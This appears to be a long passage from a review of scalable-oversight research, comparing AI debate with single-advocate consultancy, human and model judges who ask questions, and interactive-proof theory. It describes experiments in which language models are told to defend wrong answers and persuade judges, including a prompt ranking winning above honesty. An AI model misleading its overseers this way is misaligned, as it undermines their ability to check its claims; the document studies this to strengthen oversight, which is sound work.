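In the story experiments, judges start with almost no opinion. People who supervise AI systems on real topics will often have one, and they might use their questions to defend it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports an experiment with 68 people recruited online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged claims from a set of 121 that specialists had checked against journal articles.

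Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds with copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which could cite reference sources, and judged the claim again. Judges could question the AI in both debates and consultancies, and nobody could stop early. Because no group was limited to reading, this experiment, like the New York one, can't isolate the effect of the questions.

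Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. There were 448 sessions of each, and the 10-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant. It came mainly from judges with mainstream views, who ended 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the gap was 4.7 points and could have been due to chance.

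Sceptics started out almost as accurate as the others, at about 61% against 64%, so a sceptical outlook did not mean being wrong about most of these claims. A mainstream outlook can also mislead, since someone who trusts masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

The most useful figures on how well questioning works come from the consultancies, where only the judge could challenge the AI. In the 140 sessions where the consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, 51% of judges had given up that answer by the end, although they could question the consultant throughout. In the 83 sessions where the judge was wrong at first and the consultant argued for the correct answer, 75% of judges accepted it. Judges resisted wrong consultants more than right ones, but not enough for most of them to keep a correct answer.

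According to the paper, disagreement with the consultant often triggered resistance. But judges switched to the consultant's side in about 60% of the sessions where they disagreed with it, which fits that claim poorly. We can't tell how many more would have switched if they had been unable to ask questions.

The opponent mainly helped judges who were already right keep their answer. Judges who started out right but only weakly confident switched to the wrong answer in 11.8% of debates, compared with 40.7% of consultancies. For judges who started out right and strongly confident, the figures were 13.1% and 26.7%. Debate was not clearly better at correcting judges who started out wrong. Of the strongly confident ones, 33.3% changed their minds in debates and 41.9% in consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance.

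Judges' confidence was also less reliable after consultancy than after debate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. After three rounds of questioning a consultant, the average judge would have scored better by always answering 50%. The same was true in most conditions in New York.

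### Reading a debate without asking anything

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the judges of debates could not ask questions. Each of the 507 participants saw one debate or consultancy about one of ten scientific or technical topics. The researchers chose topics on which many people would have a vague and possibly mistaken opinion. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements about the topic, stated their confidence, and went through three rounds.

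In one debate, for example, the two specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it paid for research but gave up after finding such flights unworkable. The debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had to stay consistent with the matching general statement. The honest debater cited Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976, and the dishonest one argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

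People in the debate condition read a finished debate in an online survey, while those in the consultancy condition were asked to question the consultant on a chat platform. Neither group could end the exchange early. The conditions therefore differed both in whether there was an opponent and in whether people could ask questions, so if the groups' results differ, we can't tell how much each feature contributed.

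Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people (p = 0.028). Questioning a consultant changed it from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 people, which could be chance. In the debate group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it. Consultancy still raised average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

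The debate group's gain cannot have come from questions, because the judges could not ask any. The group also happened to start 10 points lower than the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. With 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the groups are too small to show that this differs from the consultancy group's 48.8%.

The table compares the two experiments by judges' initial beliefs. For the second experiment, "correct" and "mistaken" refer to the general statement the judge chose, and accuracy refers to the specific one.

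| Claims | Protocol | Could judges ask? | Judges' starting view | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 | Debate | Yes | Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 |
| COVID-19 | Debate | Yes | Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | Yes | Mainstream | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| COVID-19 | Consultancy | Yes | Sceptical | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| Science and technology | Debate | No | Correct | 61.7 | 70.2 |
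| Science and technology | Debate | No | Mistaken | 20.0 | 44.4 |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | Yes | Correct | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Science and technology | Consultancy | Yes | Mistaken | 37.5 | 34.4 |

People with a mistaken general view improved most after reading a debate, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they stayed below chance. With only 45 people in this group, the change is not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. Those who started with the correct view gained 8.5 points, which is not significant either. The clearest pattern in both experiments is that most groups became no more accurate with a single advocate, even though every judge could question it. Only sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment improved, by 5 points.

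Another condition in the 2026 experiment comes closer to letting a judge question both sides. After reading a debate, 105 people joined a chat with two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, each defending one of the two statements. Everyone had three turns of at most 50 words. Accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the chat, as nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it. Confidence rose from 71 to 76.

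A gain of three people out of 105 could easily be due to chance. The researchers also presented the chat as a discussion among several judges, did not tell participants what they were talking to, and used different models from those that had debated. Participants may have had little reason to question the models, so the result is better evidence about the effect of an extra round of argument than about the effect of asking questions.

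## Language models as questioning judges

Training a model through debate would require judging far more debates than people could read, so a language model would probably judge many of them and could also question the debaters. When Khan and colleagues let model judges ask questions, the questions helped none of the judges and seem to have made them less accurate.

### How a model becomes the questioner

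A language model writes only when a program calls it, so the experimenter decides when it asks questions and what form they take. Khan and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo between rounds with a prompt that contains the question, the two answers and the transcript so far. They tell the model that it has not read the story and should trust only verified quotes. They also suggest tactics, such as asking debaters to clarify whatever looks most suspicious, or probing a flawed argument until its inconsistencies are obvious. The model thinks in a private scratchpad about which questions would matter most, then writes one question for each debater. Both debaters can read both questions before the next round.

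This questioner has fewer powers than the judges in New York. It can't end the debate or post a credence, and it has to question both debaters every time, even if only one of them has something to explain.

After the last round, a model received a new prompt with the whole transcript and picked an answer. GPT-4-Turbo always asked the questions, so when another model gave the verdict, it was judging answers to questions it hadn't asked. Even when GPT-4-Turbo gave the verdict, it could read its earlier questions but not the scratchpad where it had worked out why to ask them, whereas a person would still remember their reasons a round later.

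### The test on 400 questions

Khan and colleagues ran this test in January 2024 with the same debaters as in their human trial, but on 400 QuALITY questions, more than eight times as many. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mixtral 8x7B. The researchers plot each judge's accuracy but do not give the figures in a table. They write in the text that letting judges ask questions did not improve accuracy for any of them, but in the chart's caption they describe a decrease.

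To compare judges of different ability, they use a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR), which they take from earlier work on weak models supervising strong ones:

PGR = (accuracy with the protocol − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the gap between a judge's naive and expert accuracy a protocol closes. Naive accuracy is the judge's accuracy from the question and answers alone, and expert accuracy is the same judge's accuracy after reading the story. A protocol that adds nothing scores 0%, and one that is as good as reading the story scores 100%. For model judges, Khan and colleagues report a naive accuracy of 48%, an expert accuracy of 92.5% and an accuracy of 75.6% with static debate. The PGR for static debate is therefore 27.6 / 44.5, or 62%, close to the 60% they report for debate. Consultancy, with an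 accuracy of 54%, recovers only about 13% of the gap. With stronger judge models, debate recovered more of the gap and consultancy recovered less.

With these figures, each percentage point of accuracy lost to questions lowers PGR by about 2.2 points, but the size of the drop depends on the judge. If a weak judge scored 50% without help and only 70% with the story, losing three points of accuracy would lower its PGR by 15 points, compared with about 7 for the judge above. Accuracy is therefore a better measure than PGR of whether questions hurt weak judges more than strong ones.

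With 400 questions, a judge who is right about 75% of the time has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a drop of less than 6 points between two such results could be due to chance. The margin is probably somewhat narrower because both conditions used the same questions. No judge improved, which is some evidence that the drops are real, but it is weaker than it seems because every judge read identical transcripts. If the debates with questioning happened to go badly for the honest side, all the judges would have been less accurate.

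### Why questions might have hurt

The two conditions also differed in the debaters' instructions. In the prompt for debates with a questioning judge, Khan and colleagues told the debaters to heed the judge's questions but to remember that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". They also told them to answer in whatever way best supported their own side. The prompt for static debates contains neither instruction. Both debaters received the new wording, but it matters more to the one arguing for the wrong answer, so some of the drop may be due to the instructions and not to the questions. Running static debates with the interactive prompt would test this. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that the human judges were equally accurate with and without questions, even though their debaters presumably had the same instructions.

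The questions may also have been poor. Nobody graded them, so there is no direct evidence, but the rule that each debater must get a question could plausibly have caused problems. If a question leads an honest debater to use 40 of a round's 150 words on a side issue, the debater has 40 fewer to answer the opponent's false claim. In consultancy, model judges did better with more rounds, which could mean that GPT-4-Turbo's questions helped, but the judges could also have improved because they grew more distrustful of the consultant.

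Questions also lengthen the transcript. The added length could explain a drop for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did worse in longer static debates, but it is unlikely to explain one for GPT-4-Turbo, which handled six rounds well. Two sets of questions add much less text than three extra rounds.

Another possibility is that model judges defer too much to an answer once they have asked for it. Khan and colleagues had trouble with deference even without questions. With their first judge prompts, relabelling all of one debater's verified quotes as unverified did not change the verdicts, so the judge was treating invented quotations like real ones. Firmer instructions largely fixed this, but some judges still occasionally believed unverified quotes. Such a judge might well accept any confident reply to its question. The debaters had a reason to give such replies, since they were promised credit in their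 prompt for answers that satisfied the judge.

### When the questioner's opinion leaks

Questions also reveal something about the person or model who asks them. In the lighthouse example, a judge might ask Debater A, "Why does none of your quotes mention a stowaway?" Anyone who reads the transcript later can tell that the questioner doubts Debater A. If a different judge gives the verdict, that judge sees the questioner's opinion along with the evidence.

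Khan and colleagues reused the New York transcripts to train GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge. They removed the human judge's last message from each of the 569 training samples because it often included a remark such as "I'm leaning towards A", and the model could have learned to copy that opinion instead of weighing the arguments. When they put transcripts into the judge's prompt as worked examples, they removed all of the human judge's messages.

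Khan and colleagues could not rule out the same problem in another analysis, in which GPT-4-Turbo judged the transcripts from the human trial. GPT-4-Turbo was generally overconfident, but its confidence matched its accuracy better on the interactive debates than on the static ones. They think this is probably because it could read what the human judge had written. A test like this partly measures the human who asked the questions, so it would make the model look like a better judge than it is.

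But leakage doesn't explain the drop in the 400-question test very well. The questioner there was GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest judge. A judge that is right 65% of the time on its own, for example, would gain ten points by adopting the opinion of a questioner that is right 75% of the time. If GPT-4-Turbo's opinions had leaked, the weaker judges should have improved, and none did. Either the questions revealed little, or GPT-4-Turbo's opinion halfway through a debate was no better than the weaker judges' opinions at the end.

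The leak could still matter when GPT-4-Turbo gave the verdict. The transcript would contain the model's own early suspicion but not the reasoning behind it, and the model might treat that suspicion as evidence that the debater was lying. An experimenter could test this by deleting the questions, or rewording them neutrally, before asking for the verdict. Some of the debaters' answers would not make sense if the questions were deleted.

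Questions also make a standard correction for bias harder to apply. Model judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so Khan and colleagues show them each static debate twice, with the two sides swapped. Swapping is easy when the arguments mention neither names nor letters. But once a judge has written "Debater A, explain this", swapping the sides would direct the question to the wrong debater, so the debate has to be run again.

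### A judge that questions only the consultant

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and turned every question into a choice between two answers.

| Task | What the questions are about | Did the debaters have a text the judge couldn't see? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Long stories | Yes |
| BoolQ | Wikipedia articles | Yes |
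| GPQA-extractive | Hard science, with an expert's explanation of the answer | Yes |
| GPQA | The same science questions without the explanation | No |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | No |
| GSM8KQA | Arithmetic word problems, answered with short programs | No |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | No |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models into common falsehoods | No |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | No |

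Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. In consultancy, the same model asks the questions and gives the verdict. After each round except the last, the researchers end the prompt by asking the judge to put "an impactful question" to the consultant. In the last round, they ask for the answer instead. They suggest no tactics. Even on tasks without a source text, they remind the judge not to trust unverified quotes, apparently because they adapted the prompt from Khan and colleagues' reading task.

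In debate, the judge only reads. Kenton and colleagues considered letting it ask questions and decided against it, because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit for either human or model judges. Their study is therefore no independent evidence about questions in debate, although it is much larger and covers many more subjects. (Their printed prompt for debaters with a hidden text does include an instruction to answer the judge's question, but this seems to be left over from the consultancy prompt.)

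Kenton and colleagues reduced both debate and consultancy from three rounds to one and found no significant difference. In consultancy with three rounds, the judge can question the consultant twice, while with one round it rules straight after the opening argument. So two questions and the consultant's replies did not measurably help the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe this as consistent with the results from QuALITY, but that is only true for debate. In Khan and colleagues' QuALITY experiment, accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds. The difference may come from the questioner, since GPT-4-Turbo asked all the questions in that experiment, while even Gemma 7B had to write its own in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

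Judges who could question a consultant were also bad at noticing when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues simulated a consultant that chooses its own answer by keeping only the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro would have given on its own. This answer was correct for 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. The judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates where one debater defended the answer it would have chosen, judges were much better at catching wrong answers, but they also rejected more correct ones.

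Debate beat consultancy overall, but a fairer test is whether judges answer more accurately with a debate than alone. Debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B when the text was hidden from the judge. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1), and lowered the accuracy of both Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had nothing to learn from debaters that were copies of itself.

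Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, half from the logic puzzles and half from TruthfulQA. Eleven of the 12 errors on the puzzles were mistakes in the judge's own logic, and the honest debater had often pointed out the flaw. Questioning the debaters would have added little, because the judge had the information and failed to use it. On TruthfulQA, half of the errors involved an ambiguous question, which the dishonest debater interpreted in a way that suited its answer. A judge could have asked both debaters how they interpreted the question, so questioning seems most likely to prevent errors of this kind.

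Asking a model judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to make it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge that writes out its own reasoning then ignores the debaters' better reasoning. A judge that asks questions might have the same problem, because it writes its own interpretation of the dispute into the transcript and then reads it back.

### Newer models and a critic

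In Elasky and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a critic commented on a strong model's solution and a weaker model judged it without being able to ask questions. They had considered letting the judge ask questions between rounds, as in earlier consultancy experiments. They dropped the idea after preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B, a far newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, showed no significant effect on accuracy. They call this result consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings.

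Both later groups thus cite the 2024 result as a reason to leave questions out, but one test with models from 2023 is limited evidence for that choice. GPT-4-Turbo may have been too weak to ask good questions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo too weak to use the answers. The preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B suggest that a newer model doesn't automatically do better, but they cover only one model and can't show whether stronger ones would.

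The rest of the experiment helps explain when a model judge can use another model's arguments. The table shows the gain from debate over consultancy in macro-F1. This score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores poorly. The last two columns show how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked the solution itself.

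| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Checked in consultancy (%) | Checked in debate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

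The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a simpler prompt, because the judge then did better in consultancy. In the first three pairs, debate helped mostly by stopping judges from accepting wrong solutions, and it reduced such mistakes by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic was better than the lone judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, tending instead to summarise what each side had claimed. With only five pairs, it is hard to separate the effects of the critic's advantage over the judge, the judge's checking and the models' general ability.

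If this account is right, it also limits how much questions can help a model judge. A question can bring out a better objection only if the critic has one, and in the last two pairs the critic probably had none. The judge would also have to check the answer. In debates, gpt-oss-20B did that for fewer than a third of its correct verdicts, even though the critic had given its opinion without being asked.

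## Questions in interactive proofs

The experiments show little sign that the judge's questions help once a debate has two sides. Questions play a much bigger role in complexity theory, which studies what computers can solve with limited time or memory. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with modest computing power questions a prover who has unlimited power but may be lying. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of a true claim (completeness), and any prover must have only a small probability of convincing the checker of a false one (soundness).

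### Two graphs and a hidden coin

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. Six points joined in a ring and six points joined in two separate triangles make different graphs, although every point has two lines in both. The difference is easy to see with six points, but 50 points can be renamed in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, and nobody knows a kind of short proof that works for every pair of different graphs.

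Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs differ. The checker can test the claim like this:

1. The checker secretly flips a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. The checker renames its points at random and sends the shuffled graph to the prover.
3. The prover says which of the two graphs it came from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the checker shuffled. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A prover making a false claim therefore passes ten rounds with probability 1/1,024, about 0.1%. If the prover passes, the checker can be almost certain that the graphs differ without having compared them or learned how they differ.

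This works only because the prover can't predict the right answer. If the prover saw the coin, or if the checker picked the graphs in a known order, a liar would pass every round. Other interactive proofs don't need secret coins. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed in 1986 that a checker who reveals every coin flip can verify the same problems with a different protocol that takes at most two extra rounds. Even then, the prover must not know the next question before answering the current one.

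### What randomness adds, and what an opponent adds

If the checker's questions involve no randomness, the prover can work them all out beforehand and write down the whole conversation. The checker could then read it, so the questions add nothing to an ordinary written proof. Such proofs can settle the problems in the class NP, where every true claim has a proof that a computer can check quickly.

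Adi Shamir proved in a paper published in 1992 that one prover can convince a checker who asks random questions of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Shamir's method uses algebra to turn a small lie into wrong values at almost every point. Suppose that a claim depends on two numbers, 3 and 5. The line 3 + 2x has the value 3 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. A prover who pretends that the second number is 6 must defend the line 3 + 3x. The two lines agree only at x = 0, so if the checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, the false line gives a wrong value at 100 of the 101 possible points. Shamir's protocol uses polynomials in many variables instead of a line. In each round, the checker picks a random point and the prover must defend the value there, until the remaining claim is simple enough for the checker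 to work out alone.

Irving and colleagues showed that a debate between two competing provers can also decide any problem in PSPACE, even if the judge asks no questions. For example, Alice states how many primes there are up to some huge number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and so on until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a 100-digit number this takes about 330 halvings, and the judge's only other work is addition and subtraction.

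| Who argues | Does the checker ask questions? | What the checker can verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prover | No, or only predictable ones | NP |
| One prover | Yes, random ones | PSPACE |
| Two competing provers | No | PSPACE |
| Two provers who can't confer | Yes, random ones | NEXP |

(The OpenAI team's cross-examination of copies also reaches NEXP.)

Bob's choice of a half serves the same purpose as the checker's random point in Shamir's protocol. A random point is likely to expose a lie because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point. Bob knows where the lie is, so he can expose it even when it is in only one place. This supports the 2018 proposal's argument that a capable opponent makes the judge's questions unnecessary, at least when the judge can check the final step.

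### How far the experiments fit

Irving and colleagues say these results are only analogies, because they assume perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. Still, the experiments partly fit the idea that an opponent can replace questions. In the trial by Khan and colleagues, human judges were equally accurate in debates with and without questions, although the trial could have missed a moderate benefit from questions. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a silent judge beat consultancy with a questioning judge on every type of task they tried.

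The theory also implies that one prover facing random questions can establish as much as two competing provers can. In experiments, however, judges who questioned a consultant were usually less accurate than judges of debates. The likely reason is that the judges asked about whatever seemed suspicious, instead of asking random questions like Shamir's, and a dishonest consultant could often give a harmless answer.

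There is also a theoretical reason not to expect the two to be equal. Shamir's result applies to computations that can be written out completely as a program. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that it fails when the computation has to consult something whose inner workings nobody can write out, such as a person's judgement or a database. The result for debate still holds then.

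Their example is a long legal contract in which a person has to judge whether each passage is right. If one bad clause among 1,000 makes the contract unacceptable, a checker who asks about random clauses will probably miss it. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no protocol with one prover can avoid this problem for all such computations. In a debate, the opponent can name the bad clause, so the person only has to judge that one.

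Chen and colleagues still want to remove the opponent, because debate relies on two equally capable models, one of them truthful. They show that one prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of the judgements are wrong. In their most efficient protocol, which guards only against provers with limited computing power, the number of human judgements grows with one divided by that share. If the result could withstand 1% of the judgements being wrong, the checker would need on the order of 100, however many the computation uses. They suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

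### A person as the checker

In these theorems the checker is a program that makes no mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces it with a person who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes. A language model (LLM) defends one fixed claim, and the person asks it for details and checks them. This is close to consultancy, except that the person's general impression of the LLM doesn't affect the verdict. The person rejects the claim as soon as one check fails, accepts it only after enough checks have passed, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

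For example, suppose an LLM draws up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the dialogue starts, the organiser lists every requirement: each session must fit the availability of its speakers and room, and no two overlapping sessions may share a speaker or a room. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and asks the LLM for the relevant entries. Suppose the organiser picks the requirement that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. If Lee's panel starts at 10:15 and Lee's keynote ends at 10:30, no answer from the LLM can make the check pass. The organiser can also ask the LLM to explain an entry, which may suggest what to look at next, but explanations don't count as evidence.

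The amount of evidence from a passed check depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. The chance that a false claim passes is then at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q)

which allows for the worst case, where every botched check lets the claim through. The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/r. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that the person is willing to take. For a risk of 5%, that threshold is 20.

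Zhang and colleagues prove that the risk never exceeds δ, however the LLM adapts its answers. If the claim is false, each check either multiplies the evidence by 1/r, with probability at most r, or ends the review, so the evidence never grows on average. Because the evidence also starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

In the test with two graphs, q is 1/2, so a checker who makes no mistakes doubles the evidence with each pass and reaches 20 after five. A checker who makes a mistake in one round out of ten needs six passes. Mistakes can also make a true claim fail a check. If the checker does each of six checks correctly 90% of the time, the chance of accepting a true claim is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the LLM answers every question perfectly. Each added check makes a false claim less likely to get through, but it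 also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim by mistake.

### When small checks beat one big check

A person might also check the whole claim once. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways to check an LLM's claim to have multiplied two 20-by-20 grids of numbers. Redoing the multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations. A quicker check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones. It takes 2,340 operations and exposes a wrong product at least half the time.

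Suppose the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Five quick checks meet both targets, with guarantees of 3.3% and 91.1%. Four checks let too many wrong products through, and six reject too many right ones. Redoing the whole multiplication gives 6.2% and 93.8%, which misses the first target because a person is more likely to make a mistake in a long calculation.

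These figures depend on guesses about how demanding each task is. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both targets too. The comparison also doesn't show that dialogue helps, since the person could run the quick checks on a written answer without asking the LLM anything.

### What the guarantee needs

The main condition is that every check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the LLM says. In the schedule, this chance comes from picking requirements at random from a complete list. Follow-up questions about something suspicious have no guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim, so the organiser can count only the chance that a round uses a random pick. The LLM also mustn't be able to alter the claim or the records during the review. If it changes its answer, the review starts again.

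The person's reliability is harder to establish. The value of c has to hold at every point in the dialogue, even if the LLM gives accurate details in a form that is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate from a group of volunteers wouldn't establish this. Their guarantees also don't cover contested judgements or claims without a definite truth value, and checking a claim against a source can't show that the source is right.

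Even with all this in place, a review may take longer than going through every requirement once. A schedule with ten sessions has 100 requirements on the organiser's list. If only one fails and the organiser checks correctly 90% of the time, it takes 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold. If the organiser picks at random in only a fifth of the rounds, it takes 1,663.

### Simulations without people

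Nobody has tested the protocol with people. Zhang and colleagues simulate it with a second model as the verifier, and most of the data come from *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026). The prover answers a multiple-choice question and gives three to five supporting claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or questions the weakest claim.

The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, and the set from Humanity's Last Exam contains 513 expert-level questions on many subjects.

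| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 |
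| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 |

Haiku was a useful verifier on GPQA Diamond, but on the harder exam it accepted 32% of wrong answers and only 25% of right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims, and so questioned only the ones it partly understood. They also told Sonnet the right answers on GPQA Diamond and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, and 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. This difference could be due to chance.

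These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because the verifier did not pick checks at random or add up evidence, and it could accept an answer without asking anything. It probably often did. In Sedoc and colleagues' main run, with Sonnet and Haiku, each problem took roughly three model calls on average. An exchange takes two calls if the verifier asks nothing, and each question adds two more, so the verifier must have asked nothing in about half of the exchanges or more. Much of what the simulations measure is therefore a second model's opinion of a written argument.

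### Random requests to a consultant

Some of the New York judges recommended asking a consultant for randomly chosen passages. The consultant can't predict the request, just as a prover can't predict a random question in an interactive proof, and it can't invent the passage because software verifies the quotes. The check is still weak because a wrong answer about a story may conflict with one sentence and fit everything else, whereas an error in a low-degree polynomial changes its value at most points.

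A consultant in New York could quote 500 characters per turn. That is 1.8% of a story of 27,700 characters, so the chance that ten random excerpts include one decisive sentence is

1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰ ≈ 17%

This slightly overstates the chance, because an excerpt may cut the sentence off. If the sentence is 100 characters long and the judge needs all of it, the chance is about 14%. Under the method of Zhang and colleagues, ten excerpts without a contradiction would raise the evidence for the consultant's answer only from 1 to 1.2.

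The table compares this with other kinds of claim, assuming that the checker never slips.

| False claim | Chance that one random check exposes it | Chance that it survives ten checks | Checks needed to get below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical graphs differ | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| An answer that a tenth of the story contradicts | 10% | 35% | 29 |
| An answer that one sentence contradicts | 1.8% | 83% | 165 |
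| A schedule with one broken requirement in 100 | 1% | 90% | 299 |

The 165 excerpts would total about three times the length of the story, so the judge would do better to ask for the whole text in order. The judge must also recognise the decisive sentence, which the judge in the consultancy about "The Cool War" failed to do with the invoice.

Chen and colleagues note that a standard method encodes any database as a polynomial, so one could encode a story this way. A single look-up could then verify a computation on the story, such as how often a name occurs. But it couldn't verify an explanation of why Pashkov sold the arms, because nobody can write out a computation that determines this.

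Random excerpts should work better when the evidence is spread throughout the text, as when the question is whether a character is usually cheerful. If a tenth of the story contradicted the wrong answer, at least one of ten random excerpts would contradict it 65% of the time. The hard QuALITY questions are probably not like that, since people usually couldn't answer them after a quick look at the story.

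## What questioning costs

Even a question that exposes nothing takes up the judge's time, and the debaters can't write the answer until the judge has asked.

### Minutes and dollars

In Khan and colleagues' trials, people spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgments, counting practice and the smaller experiments. That is a little over nine minutes per judgment, or about $5.40 at $35 an hour. The average covers both debates and consultancies, static and interactive, and the researchers don't report separate times.

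The program generated a static debate in full before the judge opened it. In an interactive debate, it generated only the first round in advance. Each later round typically took 30 to 60 seconds after the judge's comment, so a judge who made two comments waited one to two minutes. That adds 11% to 22% to the time an average judgment takes and $0.58 to $1.17 to its price. Writing the comments takes additional time.

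A judge could avoid waiting by working on several debates at once, but then has to remember each of them. In New York, participants could take their turns whenever they liked, although Michael and colleagues set aside times each week for working together. In the three-round debate about "The Cool War", the judge who had overlooked the quote about small arms apologised in the next comment, apparently a week later, with "not sure where I was mentally last week".

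### Sixteen versions of every answer

Khan and colleagues picked each argument from 16 versions. They rejected versions shorter than 70 words or longer than 150, so they generated three candidates for every version they needed. That makes 48 candidates per argument and 288 for a three-round debate between two debaters.

Debaters also write 288 candidates for an interactive debate of the same length, but only the 96 for the opening statements can be reused with another judge, because the rest are written after the first judge starts commenting. If ten people read one static debate, the debaters write 288 candidates in total. If ten people each question the debaters after the same opening statements, the total is 96 + 10 × 192, or 2,016, which is seven times as many.

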